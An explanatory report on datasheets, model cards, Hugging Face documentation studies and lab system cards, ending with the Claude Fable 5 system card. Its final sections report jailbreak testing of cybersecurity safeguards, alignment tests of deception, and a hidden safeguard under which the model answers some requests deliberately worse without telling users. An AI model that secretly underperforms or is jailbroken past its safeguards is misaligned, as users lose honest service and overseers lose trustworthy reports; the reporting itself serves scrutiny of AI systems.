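# Model cards and datasheets for datasets: the AI field's own disclosure labels

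## The two original proposals: datasheets in 2018 and model cards in 2019

Datasheets and model cards are documents in which the makers of a dataset or a trained AI model describe it for the people who will use it. A datasheet covers why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and how others should use it. A model card covers the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Two overlapping groups of researchers, many of them at Microsoft and Google, proposed datasheets in 2018 and model cards in 2019, and Timnit Gebru worked on both. The model-sharing site Hugging Face uses shorter versions, and the large AI laboratories now publish "system cards" that often run to hundreds of pages.

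A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, each with a note on whether the person is smiling. A model is a program trained on such examples by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the notes. Someone who downloads the finished model sees neither the examples nor the training, and cannot tell by looking which people the model will get wrong. Buyers of capacitors or tinned soup know about as little about how the product was made, but they get a label. In electronics, customers insist on one. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues argued in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that a hardware builder would not buy a part without a datasheet, because the builder could not know how the part would behave. In food, the US Congress made the "Nutrition Facts" panel compulsory on many products in 1990, as Holland, Hosny and colleagues recount in *The Dataset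 Nutrition Label* (2018). AI developers, by contrast, trained models on datasets whose limits they did not know, and no general law required anyone to publish test results with a model.

### Datasheets: fifty questions for the maker

Gebru and colleagues posted their first draft on 23 March 2018, and the journal version followed in December 2021. The final form has fifty questions in seven groups, plus an open "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. The groups follow the life of a dataset from the first idea to its upkeep. One question from each, some of them shortened, gives the flavour:

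| Group | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who funded the creation of the dataset? |
| Composition | Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies? |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent to its collection and use? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data as well as the cleaned version? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used? |
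| Distribution | Do outside parties restrict the data through copyright or other claims? |
| Maintenance | Who will support, host and maintain the dataset? |

Several questions apply only to data about people, which Gebru and colleagues define broadly enough to include any text that people wrote. They also ask dataset makers to read the questions about composition and collection before gathering any data. A team that knows it will have to report how much it paid its crowdworkers, or whether an ethics board reviewed the project, can still change its plans.

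About two years of trials shaped this list. The team began by filling in the form for two well-known datasets made by other people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs for testing whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person, and a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had sorted into positive and negative. They picked these two largely because their documentation was exemplary. Even so, the published datasheet for the film reviews has entries marked as unknown. If a dataset's makers did not write something down, an outsider who documents it later usually cannot recover it.

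The team next gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies to see where the form failed. The 2018 draft included the question "Is the preprocessing software available?", which an engineer could answer with just "yes", so the final version adds a request for a link. The draft also ended with a block of questions called "Legal & Ethical Considerations". Product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they met them at the relevant stage of the work, so Gebru and colleagues moved them into the other groups. They don't report how many teams took part or how many questions went unanswered, so this is only a practitioner's observation.

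One question in the draft was whether the dataset complied with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. After legal review, the team replaced such questions with requests for facts that bear on compliance, such as the exact wording of the notice that people received about the data collection. Engineers then don't have to make a legal judgment, and readers arguably learn more than they would from a bare "yes, compliant". Another question in the draft was whether the dataset unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a social group, and how the makers had dealt with that. The nearest question in the final version is what a future user would need to know to avoid treating people unfairly. A team can answer that without admitting a fault, so the change probably brings in more answers, but milder ones.

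Gebru and colleagues also opposed automating the form. They granted that automatic documentation is convenient, but they mainly wanted dataset makers to reflect carefully on what they are doing, and software that fills in the answers removes that reflection. In the draft, they had hoped to reduce the work with an interactive survey that would turn answers into a finished datasheet. This is compatible with their objection, since a person would still have supplied the answers.

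Holland and colleagues took nearly the opposite view of automation. Their Dataset Nutrition Label has seven modules, and they built a prototype on a database of drug-company and device-maker payments to doctors. People write some modules, such as the account of where the data came from, while software can generate others from the data, such as summary statistics and charts comparing variables. The disagreement is mostly about whom the label serves. Holland and colleagues wrote for a data specialist choosing between datasets, who would find a computed count of missing cells more useful than the maker's recollection. But software can't determine from a table of numbers why someone collected the data or whether the people in it agreed. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a form specifically for language data, meant to expose the problems that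 arise when developers use data from some populations to build technology for others.

Datasheets have limits that no rewording would fix. Makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset. They often need to know who belongs to a group to check whether the data is skewed against it, and privacy may keep that information from them. Much machine-learning data is scraped from websites, with no practical way to ask for consent afterwards. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a candid datasheet could expose a company to legal trouble, bad publicity or the loss of trade secrets. Companies with something to hide therefore have the strongest reason not to complete one. Filling in a datasheet also takes time.

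### Model cards: nine sections on one or two pages

The 2018 draft of the datasheets paper ended by calling for a matching form for trained models. Gebru then joined a group at Google that wrote one. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. They circulated the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in Atlanta the following January. Their card has nine sections, which are easiest to understand through the sample card they drew up for a smile detector.

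1. **Model details** cover who built the model, when, which version it is and what type. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto made the smile detector in 2018. It is a convolutional neural network, a standard design for image recognition, which they first trained to recognise faces and then adjusted to sort photographs into smiling and not smiling.
2. **Intended use** covers purposes, users and "out-of-scope" uses. The detector is for things like finding the smiling pictures in an album or describing a photograph to a blind person. It is unsuitable for reading emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked.
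3. **Factors** are the circumstances that could change how well the model works: groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as lighting. The makers list the factors they consider relevant and, separately, those they tested.
4. **Metrics** are the measures of performance, with the reasons for choosing them and some indication of uncertainty.
5. **Evaluation data** identifies the test set, which should be open to outsiders. For the detector it is the test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.
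6. **Training data** should ideally have the same level of detail. Here it is another portion of CelebA.
7. **Quantitative analyses** hold the results themselves, split by the chosen factors.
8. **Ethical considerations** cover sensitive data, possible harms and what the makers did about them. The detector's entry is two short sentences, to the effect that the faces belong to public figures and that the makers inferred nothing new about them.
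9. **Caveats and recommendations** take whatever is left over, such as groups missing from the test.

The third section of the smile detector's card lists relevant factors, which include gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The makers tested only gender and age group, because CelebA has labels for those two alone. A reader who compares the factors listed with those tested can see that nobody has checked how the detector performs on dark skin, and the caveats repeat this.

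Mitchell and colleagues allow exceptions in two sections. They write that the model details should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also concede that information about the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and then ask only for basic facts about which groups the data contains. These concessions are reasonable if the aim is to get companies to take part at all. But a second sample card, for a commercial product, already uses the training data exception. It lists the data as "proprietary" and briefly describes the kind of comments included.

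### Why one average is not enough

The central requirement of a model card is disaggregated results, meaning test results reported separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. An average can look good even when a model performs badly on one group. Gebru and colleagues had pointed to an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were close to perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to about a third of darker-skinned women.

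Mitchell and colleagues also ask for intersectional results, meaning results for combinations of groups such as older men or Black women. They take their argument from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Hiring looked fair when counted by sex alone or by race alone, even though a Black woman had no chance of a job there.

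The smile detector's results follow the same pattern. The program calls a face smiling if its score exceeds 0.5, and at that cut-off the makers report a range of 4% to 14% for all four types of error. But the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for the other groups, which means the program is wrong unusually often when it calls an older man smiling. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the program misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may be a poor choice for a diverse audience and that training on more pictures of older men could help.

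The four error types are easy to confuse, and the published sample card's definitions of the last two read like the first two. To tell them apart, suppose a smile detector classifies photographs of 100 older men. It correctly labels 30 of them as smiling and 48 as not smiling, but wrongly labels 12 as smiling and 10 as not smiling.

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling men whom the detector calls smiling: 12 of 60, or 20%.
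- The false negative rate is the share of smiling men whose smiles it misses: 10 of 40, or 25%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong: 12 of 42, or 28.6%.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong: 10 of 58, or 17.2%.

Now add 900 other people, on whom the detector does well. The counts, in the same order, are 430, 20, 20 and 430.

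| Error rate (invented data) | 100 older men | 900 others | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 20.0% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| False negative | 25.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| False discovery | 28.6% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| False omission | 17.2% | 4.4% | 5.9% |

A maker who publishes only the last column reports a false discovery rate of 6.5% and leaves out the 28.6%. Splitting the results by sex alone would hardly help, because the high rate shows up only when they are split by both age and sex. If half of the 900 are younger men, with half of each count, the rate for all men is 22 wrong verdicts out of 267, or 8.2%.

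Each further split also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the rates less certain. The 28.6% is based on 42 verdicts, and its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 17% to 44%. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals alongside the rates. They also note that public test sets with the necessary labels were still uncommon, and that labelling people by race or gender is itself sensitive.

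Which error matters most depends on the person. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in surveillance, the people watching may care most about missed targets, while the people being watched may care most about false alarms. The paper recommends publishing all four error rates and explaining which one the developers tried hardest to reduce.

The paper's other sample card describes a text classifier, the toxicity score in Perspective API, which Google's sister company Jigsaw developed in 2017 to help moderators find abusive comments. The card's intended uses exclude fully automatic moderation. It reports "pinned AUC", which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments when comments about one group are mixed with comments about others; a perfect score is 1.0. The testers created synthetic comments by inserting words for different identities into template sentences, because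 some groups attract so much abuse in real comments that a model can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

The makers tested two versions. Version 1 performed badly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly. Each release needs its own card, because the two models had quite different faults under the same product name, and a card for one would mislead users of the other. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that cards at launch might have caught some of the bias sooner. They may be right, but a card at the first launch would have helped only if someone had thought to run that test. The paper that published the test sentences dates from 2018, a year after the classifier, and users had already run into the fault by then.

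### Where the analogies come from and where they break

The original papers on datasheets and model cards draw on several different precedents, although people often loosely call both forms "nutrition labels for AI". Both papers explicitly refer to the electronics datasheet. Gebru and colleagues describe the one for a small aluminium capacitor, which gives its operating temperatures, tolerances, dimensions and performance curves. Mitchell and colleagues cite the electronics industry's practice of testing parts under different conditions.

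Food plays a much smaller part. The model cards paper mentions it once, in a remark that "warning labels on food and toys" inspired the section on out-of-scope uses. The full nutrition analogy comes from Holland and colleagues, who also looked at whether food labels work. In the surveys they cite, more than 80% of American consumers said they looked at the nutrition panel when choosing food, and about a third said they had stopped buying some product because of it. The same research found that shoppers were confused by the "Daily Value", the benchmark meant to give the numbers meaning. Model cards have no such benchmark, so readers have to decide for themselves whether a 14% error rate is acceptable.

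Mitchell and colleagues draw their case for disaggregation from car safety and medicine. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. The medical example is a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration rule, *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications*, which requires drug companies to present evidence of safety and effectiveness by gender, age and race when they apply for approval.

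This last precedent fits worst, because the FDA can refuse to file an application that lacks a proper analysis by sex, according to the US health department's summary, *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements* (2025), whereas nobody had that power over a model card in 2018 and 2019. Even with a regulator, practice lagged in medicine more widely. Gebru and colleagues cite a finding that as late as 2013 most federally funded clinical trials, a broader category than drug applications, still did not break down their results by sex.

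The electronics analogy also fails on testing standards. Thousands of experts work on the international standards behind a capacitor's datasheet, so a buyer can compare two manufacturers' figures. For machine learning, Mitchell and colleagues write, "there are no standard stress tests", so each maker picks the test, the groups and the cut-off. *FactSheets* (2018) is an IBM proposal for documenting finished AI services, modelled on the declarations in which suppliers vouch for their own products. In it, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues warned that a supplier free to choose the test conditions may choose flattering ones. They wanted fixed, precisely defined measures that customers could reproduce. They did not yet want compulsory outside testing, because it could stifle a young industry before anyone knew which requirements tracked safety.

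Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They thought it unlikely that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. They recommended using cards alongside third-party audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail.

Readers can check only some of the claims without such help. Anyone who has the smile detector and the public CelebA photographs can recompute the error rates on the detector's card, and anyone with a copy of a dataset can count its entries. But readers have to trust the maker about whether the people in a dataset consented or what the crowdworkers earned, and no one outside Jigsaw could compare the toxicity card's description of its training comments with the comments themselves.

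## Model and dataset cards on Hugging Face: how much is filled in

The original proposals came with a few sample documents, but Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a trained model or a dataset for others to download, now hosts well over a million model cards. Hardly any of their writers were required to disclose anything, so the cards are good evidence of what makers disclose voluntarily.

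### A README file with a machine-readable header

Each model on Hugging Face has its own folder of files, called a repository. The model card is a text file in that folder, named README.md, that the site displays as the model's web page. The format arrived at Hugging Face after Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the model cards paper, moved there from Google, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

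The file starts with a header of labelled entries that software can read, such as the licence, the training datasets, the task and sometimes test results. These entries let people search the site for, say, speech recognition models. The rest of the file is ordinary text, for which Hugging Face offers a template. The usual sections are training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. Environmental impact and getting started did not have their own sections among the original nine. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and a maker can upload a model with no card.

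Researchers have mostly judged these cards by completeness, the share of expected sections that contain something. Software can check this on thousands of cards, but it does not measure whether the content is true.

### The 2022 baseline

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 model repositories on 1 October 2022. The 32,111 with a card accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The paper's text gives the share with a card as 44.2%, but the counts give 42.8%, as does one of its captions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports 1,247,149 cards among roughly two million models. The median card had about 238 words.

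What makers wrote about in 2022 was very uneven:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Most makers described how they built the model, but few described how well it works or where it fails. Mitchell and colleagues had made test results central to the card. Popular models did better, but by this count most of them still lacked an evaluation section. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for model type.

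The evaluation sections tended to report one figure for the whole test set. The 15.4% figure therefore overstates how often cards gave disaggregated results, the main thing the original proposal asked for. Even long cards for popular models rarely include them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) took 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from among the site's 1,000 most popular models and sorted their contents under the original headings. Forty-four had no intersectional results. Groups of people may not be relevant to a few of these models, such as one that forecasts time series, but that can't account for all 44.

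Of the 32,111 cards, 639 had a section on environmental impact, but 542 of those contained stock text that the model-building tools AutoNLP and AutoTrain had inserted. Fewer than a hundred cards had any other text on the subject.

All these rates come from keyword detection. Liang and colleagues removed tables, code, links and images, then searched the remaining headings and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for instance, put a section under environmental impact. The software assigned a category to 89.51% of sections. The paper presents this figure as proof of reliability, but it includes any sections the software put in the wrong category. Keyword detection also cannot distinguish a careful account of a model's faults from one vague sentence. It may miss limitations described in unusual words, and results that appear only in a table or a linked paper.

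### Whether a card brings more downloads

Models with cards drew nine-tenths of the downloads, which might equally mean that cards attract users or that makers of popular models take more trouble over their cards. To test whether cards attract users, Liang and colleagues chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

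Downloads across the whole site rise and fall for reasons that have nothing to do with cards. The method, called difference-in-differences, removes these shared swings by subtracting the change in the control models from the change in the treated ones:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (controls after − controls before)

The team divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average so that one very popular model could not dominate the results. In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, essentially no difference. In the second batch, downloads rose 29.0% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change.

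This is weak evidence that cards raise downloads. The whole effect comes from 16 models, and much of it could be due to a few of them becoming popular for unrelated reasons. The Thanksgiving holiday doesn't easily explain why the first batch showed no clear effect, though Liang and colleagues suggest it hid one. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday lull should have reduced downloads of the controls as well. Liang and colleagues do say that the sample was small and call for larger randomised studies.

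Download counts are also a doubtful measure of whether a card works. Scripts download many models without anyone reading the card, and a frank limitations section should lead some readers not to download the model.

### The most popular models in 2026

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt, and "open-weight" means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Of the 500, 99.6% had a card, 85.0% stated a licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. The study did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because the Qwen cards don't mention it.

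The 75.2% does not show that makers have become franker since 2022, when 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, because the two samples are not comparable. The earlier one included every card on the site, even those for student projects and abandoned experiments, while the later one covers only the most popular models of one kind. The search terms also differed. Chae and colleagues took theirs from a US government list of generative AI risks, and a card can mention information security without describing any limitation. They also complain that safety sections often stop at phrases like "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or what went wrong.

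Within the 500, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The model's developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of these keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom four-fifths. The median card length was 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular one, but the two groups overlap a lot. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time.

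Both findings can be true, because Wu and colleagues compared popular models with obscure ones, whereas all 500 models in the other sample were already popular. The two studies also measured different things. Popular models' cards had more code examples and more links to software and papers, but popular and obscure models differed at most negligibly in whether the card's header reported test results. The extra text seems mostly to help people run the model. Like the 90.5% figure, this is an association and doesn't show that longer cards make models popular.

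### How the count depends on the method

Completeness is hard to measure partly because model makers use different names for the same sections. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading commercial and open models. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Anyone comparing two models has to find the matching sections, as does any software that measures completeness.

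The three researchers also graded the 100 cards on eleven topics, marking each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered evaluation metrics, whereas only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section in the 2022 data. About 65% said something about safety evaluation and about 60% about bias, often superficially. Most of the gap on evaluation must come from the choice of cards and the method, since a passing mention of accuracy counts in this study but may not have counted in the earlier one. Mamirov and colleagues chose cards for diversity rather than at random, so their percentages do not describe the whole site. For a separate scoring of 50 models, they had three language models search public documents and vote on each entry. This cost less than $3, but they report no comparison with human graders.

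Another automated count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), found much lower completeness. It used a tool to compile a "bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average inventory scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, but that includes full marks for every model on required fields such as a serial number, which describe the inventory and not the model. On the fields that correspond to a model card, the average was 19.51%. About 73% of the inventories gave a licence and 39% named a dataset.

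The low figure is also biased, because the tool needs labelled entries and can miss a limitation explained in plain prose. No model scored above 50% on the model-card fields, so the tool may be unable to find some of those fields at all. The 19.51% is a fair estimate of what another program could extract from the cards, but a patient reader would probably find more.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten model cards by hand and still found gaps. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or results. Four of the five cards that earlier researchers had praised assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the five cards for models then trending on Hugging Face did.

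Mahule's 2026 paper *From Claims to Compliance* examined whether an outsider can check a claim from the information published with it, which none of these counts measures. It graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest were in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

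A filled-in safety section therefore doesn't reliably mean that a reader can check its claims, though an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. The percentages should be read with caution because they pool cards with HELM reports, which exist to publish test results and may well have better support, so the rate for cards alone could be lower. The confidence interval around the 38.1% (33.5% to 42.8%) accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another grader would read the scale differently.

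### Dataset cards

Hugging Face's dataset card is a much shorter form of the datasheet. The template that researchers examined in 2023 has five sections with 17 subsections, compared with the datasheet's fifty questions. The sections cover the dataset's description, structure and creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information such as the licence. The template has a subsection for sensitive personal information but no heading for consent, funding or upkeep, all of which the original datasheet covers.

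*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covers all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. More than half had a card file, but 6,578 of those files were empty. That left 7,433 datasets, or 30.9%, with any documentation, and these accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% of the cards had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

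A card can have all five sections but very little text in one of them. In the top 100 cards, the section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, made up 2.1% of the text, while the description and structure sections together made up about 70%. Makers who wrote about considerations used 98 words on average, enough for a few specific warnings, such as that fewer than half the speakers in a set of recordings are women.

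Yang and colleagues searched for the template's exact section titles, so their test would fail a thorough card that used its own headings and pass a card with little written under the standard ones. Reading the cards exposes the second error. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), researchers coded 321 dataset cards by content. The main sections were all present, but 10 of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of cards. Only 18% of the cards identified who had produced the source data.

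Newer evidence on datasets is less direct. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) compares model cards and data cards that language models compiled from research papers, code and Hugging Face pages. The data cards were considerably fuller than the model cards, mostly because of technical detail, but had little on privacy, legal matters and limitations. These results reflect what information is public anywhere, so they can't update the 30.9% figure. They suggest that makers often don't record the missing facts at all, in which case a better template alone wouldn't get them disclosed.

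### Cards drafted by language models

Toma and colleagues tested whether a language model could write cards when makers don't. They removed the existing cards from their 48 repositories and gave the remaining files, along with any research papers, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told it to fill in the standard template, cite a source for everything and write "Insufficient information" where it had none. A panel of language models then checked each section against the cited files. The panel found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and one to three faulty sections in each of the other 22.

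About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% or so were guesses, as when Gemini inferred a model's language specialty from its name. Some errors came from conflicts in the makers' own documents. The draft card for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, repeated a technical setting from the research paper, but the model's configuration file had a different number. A drafting tool that flagged such conflicts would help even makers who write their own cards.

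The score of 26 out of 48 is only a rough guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main judges of its own work, and Toma and colleagues did not check the verdicts by hand. They also sampled popular, well-documented models, while the models that most need a card tend to have little for the software to read. Of the 48 repositories, 26 came with a paper. When the researchers withheld the papers, none of those 26 drafts contained anything about why the makers chose their training data.

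Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *MetaGAI*. Ten language models wrote model and dataset cards from research papers alone, and the team compared the drafts with 2,541 reference cards. Completeness and quality were largely separate. For model cards, Google's Gemma 3 filled in 73% of the fields that the reference cards had, with a quality score of 3.94 out of 5, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini filled in only 22% but scored 4.28. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed best, with 79% and 4.55, but its lead may be partly an artefact because it had helped find the evidence for the reference cards. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as "structured preliminary drafts subject to human oversight".

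Gebru and colleagues had objected to automation because it removes the reflection that a datasheet is meant to prompt. These experiments do not test this directly, since they measure the text and not how writing it affects the maker, but the pattern of gaps fits the objection. In Toma and colleagues' test, the software did better than the human authors on a technical matter, leaving the preparation of the test data blank in 20 cards, compared with 36 of the originals. It did worse on caveats, which it left blank in 12 cards, compared with 3 of the originals. When the researchers used another Gemini model to rearrange 48 existing cards, it copied the template's instructions into the section on ethical considerations in ten of them, and a completeness count could easily score those sections as filled in.

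Newer models will probably make fewer copying mistakes. Missing information is harder to fix, because software working from the files can only include what the makers recorded. Of the 48 cards that Gemini drafted, 41 had nothing on intersectional results, and no drafting tool can supply those results if nobody ran the tests.

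## System cards from the large laboratories: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Most cards on Hugging Face are short and have gaps. The large AI laboratories have the staff to write more, and they now publish so much that readers struggle to find the important parts. A system card is a laboratory's report on a released model and its safeguards, such as filters, standing instructions and monitoring. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long when it came out on 9 June 2026.

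### From models to systems

Meta published a pilot system card in February 2022 for the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta argued that a model card covers one model, while a product usually combines several models with other software, and these other parts may change how a model behaves. In April 2022 OpenAI published a document on the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2, crediting model cards and system cards as inspiration. The document covered the model, the filters on users' requests and the limits on access. OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in March 2023. It included tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

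A result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 supports Meta's argument. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and counted how often the model responded appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations when testers used the bare model through the developer interface. In Anthropic's own app, where a "system prompt" gives the model standing instructions, the figure was 96%. The 38-point gap is much larger than the margins of error, which were 14 and 6 percentage points respectively. A developer who saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate the bare model, so Anthropic prints both and advises developers to add similar safeguards.

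### What the 319 pages contain

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use. When its classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) detect a topic such as hacking or advanced biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. The corrected card has 317 numbered pages:

| Part | Pages | Main content |
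|---|---|---|
| Opening matter | 14 | Corrections, summary, training data, safeguards |
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | Hacking ability, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Harmful and sensitive requests | 17 | Child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
| Safety as an agent | 11 | Misuse and hijacking of the model when it operates software |
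| Alignment | 119 | Deception, recklessness, behaviour under test |
| Model welfare | 34 | The model's apparent preferences and its statements about itself |
| Capabilities | 56 | Scores on coding, science, office work and other tasks |
| Appendix | 11 | Interview results, blocked websites |

Two years earlier, the card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Alignment, which had no section in the 2019 model card, now takes up more than a third of the document. The training data is described in about half a page. The description names broad kinds of source, such as public web pages and text generated by other models, and its longest paragraph is about the web crawler.

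Some of the length is useful. In one exercise, biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialist biologists, though six teams are a small sample. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. A card that reported only that the threshold was not crossed would have left out how close the decision was.

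### Who ran the tests

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that its tasks could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The card's summary mentions only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion, which is accurate but leaves out METR's caveats.

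The outside evidence on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was mixed. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and none that worked generally.

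These results are hard to compare. The contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, and could not automate their attacks through the developer interface. The institute warned that the time it had needed did not measure how robust the safeguards were relative to others. In its summary, Anthropic calls breaking them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which fits the contest results better than the institute's interim findings.

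Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The card does not name this partner, so readers can't ask how it ran the test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* set out to assess this kind of verifiability, among other things.

### How the corrections work

The card opens with a dated list of changes. On 11 June Anthropic corrected mislabelled charts and the stated setting at which Fable 5 had done best at running a simulated vending-machine business. On 25 June it changed the summary's rating of alignment risk, roughly the risk of serious harm from the model acting against its makers' intentions, from "low" to "very low". The body of the card had said "very low" all along, so the summary's rating was wrong for the first 16 days.

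The difference between the two ratings matters to Anthropic. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. In the card for the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low rather than very low" because reports of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A reader who had seen only the uncorrected June summary would have thought the rating had not changed.

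The list describes each change but doesn't always preserve the old wording. This matters most for the largest change of 11 June, in which Anthropic rewrote its account of a safeguard that had caused an outcry.

### The hidden safeguard

In its launch post, Anthropic announced new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It promised to inform users whenever one of these classifiers handed their request to Opus 4.8. The system card described a further safeguard against people developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard covered requests such as help with designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but deliberately less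 well and without telling the user. Anthropic's possible methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model.

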